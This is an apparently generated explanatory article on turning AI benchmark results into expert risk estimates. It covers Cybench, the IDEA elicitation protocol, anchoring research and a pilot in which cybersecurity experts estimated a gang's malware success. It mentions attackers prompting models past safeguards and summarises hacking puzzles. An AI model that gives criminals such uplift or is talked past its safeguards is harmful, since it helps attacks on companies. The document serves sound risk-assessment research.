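# How benchmark results shape experts' probability estimates of AI risk

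## What are experts asked to do with a benchmark result?

People who assess the risks of AI often want a probability that nobody can measure directly, such as the chance that criminals with access to a certain language model will break into a company's network. They can measure how the model does on a test, so they show the result to experts in the field and ask them to estimate the probability. Only a few small studies, in cybersecurity and biosecurity, have examined how well this works, though there is much more research on expert judgement in general.

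Experts may be asked to estimate an attacker's chance of success with a language model, given the hardest problem that model can solve. In one such question, a cybercrime group has sent tailored phishing emails to a large American company and got into its systems. It must now create malware and install it there, and has a 25% chance of managing this step without AI. The hardest problem its model can solve is "Unbreakable", which requires slipping a forbidden command past the input filters of a Python program. The fastest human team took 123 minutes to solve it.

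In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked a small panel of cybersecurity experts to turn a benchmark result into a probability estimate. An expert who answers 32%, for example, has judged what the model's result on the task shows about its abilities, how much a model with those abilities could help a moderately skilled gang, and how much of that help would remain effective against the target company's defences.

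### The terms in the question

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to measure what a model can do. "Unbreakable" is one of the 40 tasks in Cybench, a benchmark made up of "capture the flag" tasks, which are security puzzles from competitions. A task's *first solve time*, the time the fastest team took to solve it, is a measure of its difficulty.

The 25% is the *baseline*, the estimated probability when the group has no useful help from AI. Professional forecasters supplied it in a separate study, so it is a judgement too. *Uplift* is the change from the baseline once the group does have that help. In symbols, for a model whose hardest solvable task is *t*:

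- baseline: p₀ = P(success | no useful AI)
- with the model: p(t) = P(success | access to the model)
- uplift: p(t) − p₀

The vertical bar means "given that", and a probability with such a condition is a *conditional probability*. A rise from 25% to 32% is an uplift of 7 percentage points, or 28% in relative terms.

Murray and colleagues told their panel to assume that the phishing had worked and that the group could use the model's full abilities, either by prompting it past its safeguards or by holding a copy of it. The 32% success rate depends on both assumptions, so it is a mistake to quote it as the real-world risk. The probability that a group would have such access is a separate estimate. If half of all such groups had access and the other half stayed at the baseline, the average success rate would be 28.5%.

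Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, take "the hardest task the model can solve" to mean that the model solves that task more than nine times in ten, solves easier tasks as well, and mostly fails on harder ones. The task therefore indicates the model's level of ability, and they encourage experts to infer what else a model at that level could do, beyond the skills the task requires.

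### Why assessors ask experts at all

A benchmark measures capability, and harm depends on a good deal more. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues write risk as a product, which for cybercrime comes to:

expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

None of these factors is a benchmark score. A model could double the harm without changing the probability of success, by letting each gang mount twice as many attacks. A capability that ruins one firm might do little damage to another with good defences. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) therefore treat capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks, and they warn that an assessment that leaves out actors and defences can come out too low as well as too high. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark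 Safety?* (2026) makes the same criticism of safety benchmarks in general, which typically offer no direct mapping from test outcomes to harm in the world. The *inference gap* is the distance between what a test measured and the conclusion that someone must draw from it.

Data on realised harm would fill the gap best, but there is little of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), produced by more than 100 independent experts, describes the evidence on emerging risks as uneven. Incident records tend to show that an attack happened but not which tools the attacker used, and the common databases of software vulnerabilities do not usually record whether AI played a part. Jackson and colleagues add that as attackers make AI part of their ordinary work, it will become harder to observe the baseline of what they would have achieved without it.

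Uplift studies could help. In these experiments, people attempt a task with and without an AI system, and researchers compare the results. This gives much more direct evidence about real-world risk than a benchmark puzzle does, but the studies are expensive, and each applies to a particular model that a newer one soon replaces. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks for their methodology largely because they are cheap and testers can rerun them on every new model. They then use human judgement to estimate real-world risk from the benchmark results.

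*Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities, with their uncertainty, from people who know a subject. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. This precedent makes AI risk estimation look somewhat more mature than it is. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail before they assign probabilities to them, but nobody can yet do the same for a general-purpose model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for frontier AI as nascent compared with practice in other safety-critical industries.

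Expert judgement still depends on the kind of data it replaces. Experts struggle to give informed answers when they have nothing to calibrate on, as Jackson and colleagues point out, so the organisers give them a benchmark result. This may be the only measurement of the AI system that the panel has. If so, it is bound to influence their answers heavily, whether or not it should.

### How the questioning runs

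Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol for both the Cybench pilot and their later work. The letters stand for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate, though the experts estimate twice. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the method in detail for conservation scientists. The protocol grew out of Australian government requests for better decisions on biosecurity, and its developers tested the full protocol in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2011.

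In the *Investigate* stage, each expert studies the question, clarifies its meaning and writes down an estimate without consulting the rest of the panel. For a quantity, the expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a degree of confidence, between 50% and 100%, that the truth lies inside the range. Experts give the extremes first so that they don't settle on a best guess and then draw a narrow range around it. For the probability of a single event, Hemming and colleagues drop the confidence question because experts would be rating their confidence in a number that already expresses how confident they are. Murray and colleagues still ask for all four numbers in this case.

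People choose different confidence levels, so the analyst rescales the ranges to a common one, usually 80% or 90%. With a best guess B, a lowest value L, a stated confidence C and a target level S, the new lower bound is

B − (B − L) × S/C

and the upper bound follows in the same way. Take an expert who thinks the malware gang's success rate is 32%, plausibly between 27% and 47%, and is 60% confident in that range. At the 80% level the range widens to roughly 25% to 52%. Its lower end now sits almost on the baseline, which amounts to allowing that the model might be no help at all. If the expert does not believe that, the second round is the time to correct it.

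During *Discuss*, the experts see each other's estimates under code names, and a facilitator draws out the reasons for the differences, for instance by asking what would have to happen for the true value to be very high. The purpose is to exchange evidence and find where experts have interpreted the same question differently, and they don't have to agree. In the *Estimate* stage, everyone gives a second private answer, which may be the same as the first.

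The *Aggregate* step combines the experts' answers by calculation. The simplest method, which Hemming and colleagues favour for now, averages the experts' lowest values, best guesses and highest values separately, though they admit that other methods have done better in recent comparisons. Murray and colleagues instead fit a distribution to each expert's answers and sample from one expert at a time, so the final result still shows the experts' disagreement.

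A worked example in the guide shows how discussion can improve estimates. Experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one gave 0.50 or less, but the remaining estimate was high enough to bring the group average to 10.16. After discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14. A single example chosen to illustrate the method is weak evidence, and these estimates could be checked against a true figure, whereas nobody can look up how often a gang with a hypothetical model succeeds in creating malware. Hemming and colleagues concede that most problems that call for expert judgement can't be checked this way either, and that a structured protocol does not guarantee accurate answers.

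They warn that experts may latch on to background information, even to irrelevant quantities in it, and recommend holding it back until the discussion, after everyone has made a first estimate. This advice fits benchmark studies badly. An organiser who asks how likely an attack is given a benchmark result has to show experts the result before their first estimate, because it is part of the question.

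### Evidence, anchor and frame

Once it is in front of them, the result can affect their estimates in three different ways.

A benchmark result can give experts evidence for their estimates. One expert in the pilot thought that the trick in the puzzle "Unbreakable" would have limited direct use for the gang, but that the same techniques could help to disguise malware and evade defences. The expert's final answer was 32%. That figure may be wrong, but it is based on a stated link between the puzzle and the attack, so a colleague who doubts the link can say why.

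A benchmark result can cause *anchoring*, in which a number or example pulls an estimate further than its evidential value justifies. Suppose an expert hears that a model solves 60% of Cybench, about what Claude 4.5 managed in 2025. The expert starts from 60%, lowers it a little for realism, and gives 50% as the gang's chance of success. But the 60% is a share of puzzles, and no arithmetic converts it into a share of attacks. If the benchmark had included enough easy puzzles for the same model to score 80%, this expert would presumably have given a higher estimate for the same gang.

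A benchmark result can also frame the question experts are asked. A *framing effect* is a change in judgement caused by expressing the same information differently. A model that scores 60% on Cybench has solved 24 of the 40 tasks and failed 16. Someone told that it solved 24 may picture a capable aid to an attacker, while someone told that it failed 16 may picture an unreliable one.

All of these can influence a single answer, so readers can't tell from "32%" alone how much of the 7-point rise came from reasoning about malware and how much came from the size of a number or the way the organisers wrote it.

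### Who uses the estimates

AI developers are the most immediate users of benchmark results. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, every member firm has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. These frameworks set capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs further safeguards. Many thresholds depend on whether the model gives attackers "significant" or "meaningful" uplift. Those words have no agreed numerical meaning, so someone has to interpret the test results. The Forum lists how to translate test performance into risk among its open questions.

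Regulators have begun to require this kind of work without specifying how to do it. The Code of Practice under the EU AI Act commits signatories to estimating and modelling systemic risk with "state of the art" methods, which it does not define. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to assess catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, and New York's RAISE Act requires safety frameworks for severe harms. Government safety institutes also run their own tests. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute and the US cybersecurity agency CISA took part as experts in the Cybench pilot, though not as representatives of their employers.

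An estimate that is too high can lead a developer to withhold or restrict a model that defenders would have used to find and patch weaknesses, since the same skill helps both attackers and defenders. It can also direct security spending to the wrong step of an attack. If the estimate is too low, a developer may release a model without the safeguards it needs. That mistake can be harder to correct, because a developer can widen access to a restricted model later but cannot recall weights it has published.

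Small errors in experts' estimates can also compound. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks and based all their estimates of AI uplift on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench (a set of real software vulnerabilities). They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. In models of this type, an attack succeeds only if every step does, so the probabilities of the steps multiply. If a misleadingly impressive benchmark result leads experts to overestimate the probability of each of five steps by a fifth, their estimate for the whole attack will be about two and a half times what it should be. Averaging over a larger panel would not correct this, because everyone on the panel has looked at the same benchmark.

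## When is a shift towards a benchmark score justified, and when is it anchoring?

An expert who raises an estimate after seeing a benchmark result may have good reason to do so. How large the rise should be depends mainly on *transfer*, the extent to which performance on the benchmark carries over to the real task of concern. For simplicity, treat transfer as a yes-or-no matter: either the skill that solved the puzzles also helps the gang to install its malware, or it does not. The chance of success is then a weighted average of the two cases:

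P(success | score) = P(transfer | score) × P(success | transfer) + P(no transfer | score) × P(success | no transfer)

Suppose two experts agree that the gang would succeed 60% of the time if the skill transfers and 27% of the time if it doesn't. (The 27% is slightly above the 25% baseline because the model may still save the gang some routine work. All these numbers are only an illustration.) They disagree about transfer. One puts its probability at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, which gives:

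- 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 27% = 53.4%
- 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 27% = 33.6%

Both experts saw the same score and their answers are almost 20 points apart, but each answer follows by the rules of probability from what that expert believes. One of them may be badly wrong about transfer, but that is a disagreement about AI models and malware, which they can debate directly. The experts in the Cybench pilot also split into two groups, which can happen without either group anchoring.

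With these success rates, the estimate comes to 27% plus 33 points times the belief in transfer. No belief about transfer can justify an answer below 27% or above 60%, so an expert who accepts both success rates and then answers 70% has made a mistake somewhere. The score itself does not appear in the arithmetic. It matters only because it can change the expert's belief in transfer. (Strictly, the two success rates should depend on the score as well. The short formula assumes that once we know whether the skill transfers, the score tells us nothing more. If transfer comes in degrees, the sum needs a term for each degree.)

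How far the score should change that belief depends on how much more likely the result is if the skill transfers than if it doesn't. Say an expert starts with a 0.5 probability that the skill transfers, and a model with a transferable skill would solve a certain puzzle 90% of the time. If a model that had only memorised similar puzzles would solve it 60% of the time, a success should raise that probability only to 0.6, and the expert's risk estimate from 43.5% to 46.8%. If the memorising model would solve it only 10% of the time, the probability should rise to 0.9 and the risk estimate to 56.7%, even though the puzzle may look equally impressive in both cases.

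In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) give the example of children who take two versions of the same test. The ten who do best on one version will usually do somewhat worse on the other. People tend not to expect this, because they think an outcome should be as extreme as the evidence for it. An expert makes the same mistake by assuming that a model with an outstanding benchmark score must be outstandingly helpful to criminals.

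Under the formula, anchoring is the part of a shift that the expert's own beliefs about transfer and success don't explain. If the sceptic who puts transfer at 0.2 sees a score of 80% and answers 45%, 11.4 points of that answer are unexplained. Anchoring on the score might explain them, but so might careless arithmetic or something the expert knows about gangs and hasn't mentioned. The formula can also miss anchoring, because an answer that fits it perfectly may still be too high if the size of the score has inflated the expert's belief in transfer.

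### Measuring the pull

Psychologists avoid most of these difficulties by using numbers that carry no information, so that no shift towards them is justified. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune for participants, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

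The *anchoring index* expresses this as a proportion:

anchoring index = (median estimate of high-anchor group − median estimate of low-anchor group) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means estimates moved point for point with it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in what they know, so only the anchor can explain a systematic difference between them.

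The index can't show which of the two anchors moved the estimates. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, dealt with this by adding a calibration group, which gave estimates without an anchor and so showed what the anchored groups would otherwise have said. They set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers, which kept the anchors within the range of what people would say unprompted.

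### Experiments with professionals

Most people can only guess at the number of African countries in the UN. Experts might do better in their own fields, and several experiments have tested this.

Northcraft and Neale (1987) asked estate agents to value a property, giving them all the same information except for the listing price. According to EdgeProp's *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties*, agents who saw a price of $119,900 valued the property at $114,204 on average, and those who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754. A $30,000 difference in listing price therefore shifted the average valuation by $14,550, an anchoring index of about 49% (calculated from means because medians are not given). A later field experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an index of 67% for professional agents.

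Some movement towards the listing price was reasonable, because a listing price is usually informative. Sellers tend to have some idea of what their house is worth, and the agents had no way of knowing that the experimenters had chosen this one. The experiment shows how strongly a plausible, professionally relevant number influences experts, but not how much of that influence was a mistake. That makes it the closest parallel here to a benchmark score, where a shift is ambiguous in the same way.

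*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested whether a number affects legal experts' sentencing even when they are told it is random. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the design. Judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation and were clearly told that the number was random. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and passed sentence. Those who saw the higher demand gave higher sentences.

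Perhaps the participants in the previous experiment hadn't believed that the number was random. In the next experiment, junior lawyers threw the dice themselves and wrote the resulting demand on their own questionnaires. The researchers had loaded the dice to produce the same two demands. Afterwards, 79% of the lawyers said that the number was irrelevant to their decision, yet the high number again led to higher sentences. The organiser of an expert elicitation therefore can't rely on experts' answers when asking whether a benchmark score influenced them.

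Experience did not reduce the bias either. According to Englich, experienced judges in this line of research differed from junior lawyers only in feeling more certain of their equally biased sentences. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a related experiment in which experienced judges gave sentences almost eight months longer after a demand for 34 months than after a demand for 12, although the demand came from someone without legal expertise. That is an index of about 0.36, the same as for the wheel. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie report a series of studies with more than 600 judges from three countries, and found that misleading reference numbers also swayed trial judges' decisions in hypothetical cases.

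Sentencing has no correct answer, so an unsure judge may have little basis for resisting the number. Software developers should have more when they estimate their own past work. In *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018) pooled experiments on 410 professionals from 15 companies. They asked one group whether they had written more than 1 line of code per hour on their last project, and the other whether they had written fewer than 200. Both groups then estimated their actual rate. Among developers with no training in cognitive biases, the median estimate was 10 lines per hour in the first group and 100 in the second.

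| Who estimated | Low and high anchor | Low and high estimate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with a wheel of fortune (Tversky and Kahneman) | 10 and 65 | 25 and 45 (medians) | 0.36 |
| Estate agents (EdgeProp, on Northcraft and Neale) | $119,900 and $149,900 | $114,204 and $128,754 (means) | 0.49 |
| Experienced judges (*Anchoring effect*) | 12 and 34 months | almost 8 months apart | about 0.36 |
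| Software developers without training (Shepperd and colleagues) | 1 and 200 lines per hour | 10 and 100 (medians) | 0.45 |

The index in this table depends on how far apart the experimenters set the anchors. Developers might have given much the same answers if asked about 400 lines per hour, and the index would then have been about half as large. The table therefore doesn't show that a benchmark score will account for about 40% of an expert's answer.

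### How well the effect has held up

Anchoring has passed checks that several other famous findings in psychology failed, though its size varies. The largest analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 results and found a standardised effect of 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). High-anchor and low-anchor groups therefore typically differed by about four-fifths of a standard deviation, which psychologists consider large. The analysts found extensive publication bias towards positive results, but the effect remained large after they allowed for it.

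A standardised effect can mislead because it divides the difference between groups by the spread of the answers. The forum post *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* discusses a replication that found a larger standardised effect than the original work but a smaller difference between the averages. The plain difference is the relevant measure for a risk estimate, because a decision-maker needs to know how many percentage points the score has added.

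Anchoring results are less consistent for what people would pay or accept for something. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 such studies, found a moderate effect, smaller than early experiments had reported. It describes later results as weaker and less consistent.

The averages also hide differences that matter for benchmarks. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or came from a different dimension from the answer (such as metres before a question about kilograms). The studies being compared may also differ in other ways, but *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* varied such features in an experiment with 1,968 participants. Anchors that were less informative about the answer had less effect, and more extreme anchors had more. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the large analysis, includes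 an experiment of the same size and reports that anchors from a different dimension had less effect there too.

So people take relevance into account, at least partly, and a benchmark score will probably influence them more than a wheel of fortune would. The form of the result probably matters too. A score of 60% is on the same scale as a probability of success, whereas the 123 minutes that the fastest team needed to solve "Unbreakable" is not. If the general finding applies, a percentage score is more likely to cause anchoring. The only percentage the experts saw in the Cybench question was the 25% baseline. Any anchoring on the number itself would then have pulled their estimates towards the baseline and made their estimates of uplift too small.

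Participants who thought they knew more about the subject also anchored less in the metastudy, which is hard to reconcile with the results for judges. Perhaps judges with general experience still don't know the right sentence for a particular shoplifter. Cybersecurity experts would be in a similar position, because they know how malware works but none of them has watched a large number of gangs use the model in question.

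### What the anchor may do to an expert's thinking

Researchers still disagree about why anchoring happens. The proposed explanations have different consequences when the anchor is a relevant test score.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to *insufficient adjustment*, in which people start from the number and move away from it but stop too soon. They also asked high school students to estimate a product within five seconds. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

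On one version of this account, people stop at the near edge of the range they find plausible. An expert who would accept any success rate from 30% to 50% would adjust down from a benchmark score of 80% and stop at about 50%, but would adjust up from the 25% baseline and stop at about 30%. The account therefore predicts the strongest anchoring in experts with the widest ranges. But if the score already lies inside the range, the expert has no reason to adjust, which Englich considers a serious limit of the theory. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) argues that people also stop early because they avoid adjustments that feel extreme.

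In *selective accessibility*, comparing the target with the anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, and those facts then shape the expert's estimate. In the last study in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, incriminating arguments came to mind more readily after a high sentencing demand than after a low one. For an expert on malware, a high score would bring to mind more of the ways the model's skills might help the gang, and fewer of the defences that might stop it. The expert's belief in transfer would rise, and the estimate would follow correctly from that belief. This is the hardest kind of anchoring to detect, because the expert can defend every step with a true statement about malware.

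According to the *scale distortion* account, the anchor changes how large a given probability seems to the expert, but not what the expert believes about the gang. Next to a score of 80%, 40% seems modest, so an expert who thinks the gang has a modest chance writes 40% instead of 30%. This account predicts a shift only in answers on the same scale as the score. If experts also ranked this attack against others by likelihood, or chose between bets on them, those answers should not change.

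A number can also influence participants because of who presents it, since they may reasonably assume that person thinks it is close to the truth. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022) warn in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* that an expert may simply adjust a value that the facilitator has stated. In a benchmark study, experts may infer from the score's prominence that the organisers consider it important. They may be right, but the organisers' opinion of the score isn't evidence about the gang.

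The experiments do not settle which process causes anchoring. The metastudy's results fit adjustment, or noise in people's judgements, better than selective accessibility, which the work on judges had supported. One reason was that distracting people with a second mental task increased anchoring. But Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) found no such effect in three replications with 657 participants, and no benefit from warning people in advance. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction away from an anchor, which the original adjustment account requires. More than one process may be involved, so an organiser can't rule out anchoring by looking for the signs of only one.

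### A score is not a wheel of fortune

Someone who runs these elicitations could object that most of this research has little bearing on their work. A benchmark measures something the model can do, whereas a number from a wheel of fortune contains no information about the United Nations. On this view, experts who move towards a high score are learning from it, and it would be unreasonable to call that a bias.

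This objection has considerable merit. Shepperd and colleagues argue similarly that if a competent project leader thinks a software task will take 10 hours, a developer who starts from that figure saves effort and may well be more accurate. An expert who ignored benchmark results altogether would be discarding evidence. The objection also explains why diagnostic numbers have a larger effect than random ones, as we would expect if people were partly learning from them.

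A benchmark score's relevance justifies some shift, but the disagreement is about how much. Nothing in the dice experiment suggests that people's tendency to follow worthless numbers disappears when a number is informative. People probably shift further than a relevant score justifies, and overlook the excess more easily because they have a good reason to shift at all.

The size of a shift doesn't show whether it is justified or due to anchoring. Suppose an expert's estimate rises from 25% to 53.4% after they see a benchmark score. The expert who gives transfer a probability of 0.8 could reach that figure by calculating correctly. The sceptic, who gives transfer a probability of 0.2, could reach it by anchoring, because the sceptic's beliefs justify only 33.6% and the other 19.8 points come from the influence of the score.

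A small shift is just as hard to interpret. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (Whitehead and Curtis, 2022) describes a study in which six experts marked the top of an oil and gas reservoir on seismic data. The organisers then gave them information on the reservoir's geology and data from six more wells. The experts hardly changed their interpretations, and two changed nothing. Whitehead and Curtis take this as a sign that the experts had anchored on their first answers. An expert who stays at 25% after seeing a strong benchmark result may also be anchoring, or may have good reason to think that the skill won't transfer.

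They also describe an elicitation for the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, in which seven experts judged the plausibility of five groundwater models. The organisers had taught the experts about anchoring beforehand and encouraged them to discuss the models. The experts still disagreed widely, and the organisers could not tell whether anchoring had affected the results because they had nothing to compare the answers with.

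### Comparisons that could separate them

A useful test for anchoring changes the score without changing the evidence. For the model that solved 24 of Cybench's 40 tasks, an organiser could add 40 puzzles so easy that everybody already assumes the model can solve them. Its score would rise from 60% to 80%, but nobody would learn anything new about it. The organiser could then randomly assign experts to see one version or the other, with a full description of the puzzles in both cases. By the transfer formula, the two groups should give the same estimate. If their medians were 38% and 44%, the index would be 6/20, or 0.3, and all of it would be anchoring, apart from chance differences between the groups.

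The opposite comparison keeps the score the same and changes what experts know about it. Both groups see a score of 60%, but one group also learns that the benchmark's solutions were in the model's training data, which makes memorisation a likely explanation. If experts are learning from the score, that group should be less confident that the model's performance transfers to other tasks, and should give lower risk estimates. If both groups give the same estimates, the experts are responding to the number and paying too little attention to what it measures.

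A third group could see which puzzles the model solved but not the total. This group would serve the same purpose as Jacowitz and Kahneman's calibration group, and would show how the evidence alone affects estimates. Also asking these experts for their belief in transfer and their estimates of the two success rates would be more informative. Their answers would provide a standard that the score had not influenced.

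All of this needs far more people than most elicitations have. If a panel of eight is split into two groups of four, a single unusual expert could produce or hide the whole difference between them. Röseler, Weber and colleagues found in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* that existing measures do not reliably identify who is susceptible, so testing each expert for a tendency to anchor and correcting their answers won't work either. Organisers can more realistically estimate the score's average effect on a group, perhaps by pooling several panels that answer the same questions.

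Comparing the estimates with the truth would be even better. If experts who see the score give estimates closer to the actual success rate than experts who don't, the score has improved their estimates overall, even if it has also anchored them to some extent. But this requires a task with an observable outcome, such as part of an attack in an uplift study.

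## What did cybersecurity experts do when shown benchmark tasks one by one?

The Cybench pilot was meant to find out whether experts could turn a benchmark result into a probability at all, so it made none of these comparisons. But Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, published individual estimates from before and after discussion, many with a written reason, and these are often more informative than the averages.

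### The workshop

The pilot divides the attack into six parts: how many gangs would try it, how often each would try, whether phishing gets them in, whether they create and install malware, whether they reach their goal, and how much damage a successful attack causes. The panel estimated only the malware part. Murray and colleagues chose it because writing malware is close to ordinary coding, which several benchmarks test.

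They picked five Cybench tasks that involved attack more than defence, were relevant to malware and varied widely in difficulty. In "It Has Begun", which the fastest human team solved in 7 minutes, the solver looks for two pieces of text hidden in a malicious script. "Network Tools" (42 minutes) requires exploiting a memory error, and "Unbreakable" (123 minutes) is the puzzle with the input filter. "Just Another Pickle Jail" (244 minutes) requires escaping a restricted Python environment. "Frog WAF" (330 minutes) requires getting past a firewall to run commands on the server behind it.

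The experts read a description of each task, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had helped to write and one of Cybench's creators had checked. For every task, the researchers asked them how likely the gang was to succeed in creating malware with the model's help, if the model could solve that task but nothing harder. The experts also knew the 25% baseline.

For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the description and enter a first estimate in a shared spreadsheet, five minutes to read and discuss each other's answers, and two and a half minutes to revise their estimates. Everyone saw the tasks in the same order, from the shortest first solve time to the longest.

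Murray and colleagues invited twenty experts, and eleven accepted. Two of those couldn't attend, and two more had to leave after the first hour. The researchers also excluded two people after later conversations confirmed that they had misunderstood the question. The published table lists seven experts. Five answered all five tasks, and the other two, probably the pair who left early, stopped after the second. If so, the table omits the excluded pair's answers, and readers can't check how much the exclusions changed the results.

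The researchers divided the panel into Group A and Group B to keep the discussions manageable. They separated colleagues from the same organisation and included people from both public and private employers in each group.

### The estimates

These are the revised estimates, in per cent, of the five experts who finished:

| Hardest task the model can solve | First solve time | Expert 1 (A) | Expert 3 (A) | Expert 4 (A) | Expert 5 (B) | Expert 7 (B) | Mean |
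|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28 | 28 | 28 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 27.0 |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 45 | 35 | 45 | 27 | 28 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | 40 | 32 | 45 | 30 | 30 | 35.4 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | 60 | 55 | 60 | 33 | 33 | 48.2 |
| Frog WAF | 330 min | 70 | 70 | 75 | 38 | 38 | 58.2 |

Murray and colleagues summarise the gang's estimated chance of success as 30–35% with the models of early 2025, an uplift of 5 to 10 percentage points. The estimate rises to 40–65% with a model that has brought Cybench to *saturation*. A benchmark is saturated when models solve nearly every task and it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones.

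The researchers did not ask the panel about the models of early 2025. In tests by the US and UK government institutes, those models reliably solved most Cybench tasks with first solve times of up to 32 minutes, and very few with longer times. Thirty-two minutes lies between the first two tasks in the table, so the researchers estimated the probability from a curve fitted to the experts' answers. A straight line between the mean answers for those two tasks gives about 33%, so the choice of curve makes little difference here.

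The range for saturation is more misleading. The revised estimates for "Frog WAF" were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, none of which is between 40% and 65%. A reader who sees only the range would probably think the panel was moderately unsure, but it had split into two groups more than 30 points apart.

This second range is also now the more relevant one. According to *CT0* (2026), the best systems went from solving under 20% of a 33-task selection from Cybench to solving over 80% within two years of releases. That measure is generous, because a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, whereas the pilot's experts had to imagine a model that solves the task reliably. Even so, the experts' answers for the hardest task now nearly apply to existing models.

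### Why the groups disagreed

Group A thought many gangs have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve complex problems would help them a lot. The group also found the harder tasks closer to real attacks. Expert 1 wrote that "Just Another Pickle Jail" involved many real-world constraints and that a model that could solve it could be useful to the attacker.

Group B replied that real malware development is messy and involves many problems that depend on each other, unlike an isolated puzzle. They added that few people know how to use a language model effectively inside a larger operation. Expert 5 admitted they could not solve "Just Another Pickle Jail" within four hours, but said that building tools around a language model is still hard. After the discussion, Expert 5 lowered their estimate from 35% to 33%.

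This is largely a disagreement about transfer. On that task Group A averaged 58.3% and Group B 33%. With the same success rates as in the earlier example, 60% with transfer and 27% without, the transfer formula reproduces both figures if Group A puts the probability of transfer at about 0.95 and Group B at about 0.18:

- 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 27% ≈ 58.3%
- 0.18 × 60% + 0.82 × 27% ≈ 33%

These inputs are illustrative, because the pilot never asked the experts for them and other inputs fit equally well. Both groups could have put the chance of transfer at 0.5 and disagreed about how much a transferable skill would help, with Group A expecting success 90% of the time and Group B 39%. The 60% figure also doesn't fit "Frog WAF", where Group A averaged 71.7%. If the formula describes their thinking at all, they must have believed that a model able to solve the harder puzzle would give more help whenever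 its skill transferred. That belief would be reasonable, but the table would look the same if an impressive puzzle had inflated their estimates.

The groups' estimates had diverged early. Their first estimates for "Network Tools", made after one five-minute discussion of the previous task, ranged from 35% to 55% in Group A and from 25.1% to 30% in Group B. The groups may have contained different kinds of people from the start, or that short discussion may have settled how each group would think about puzzles for the rest of the workshop. There is no way to tell which, because there were so few people and they weren't randomly assigned.

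The panel held fewer than five independent opinions, so any confidence interval that treats the five experts as independent will be too narrow. The two Group B experts who finished gave identical revised estimates for four of the five tasks.

The real uplift could be lower than Group B's cautious estimates, since a model might give the gang no help at all, though Murray and colleagues suggest that these estimates could represent the minimum to expect. Later research at RAND supports part of Group B's case. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in RAND's earlier experiment generally struggled with offensive tasks even when they had AI, and that the measured uplift was not statistically significant. It also reports that the AI capabilities of April 2026 put offensive cyber skills within reach of many more people,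 without special expertise. Group B's argument about scarce skill may therefore have been right for the models of 2025 but much weaker a year later.

### Did the rising order push the estimates up?

Some participants said afterwards that they felt inclined to raise their estimate with each new task, because the tasks came in order of first solve time. If they had simply followed this inclination, their estimates would have risen every time.

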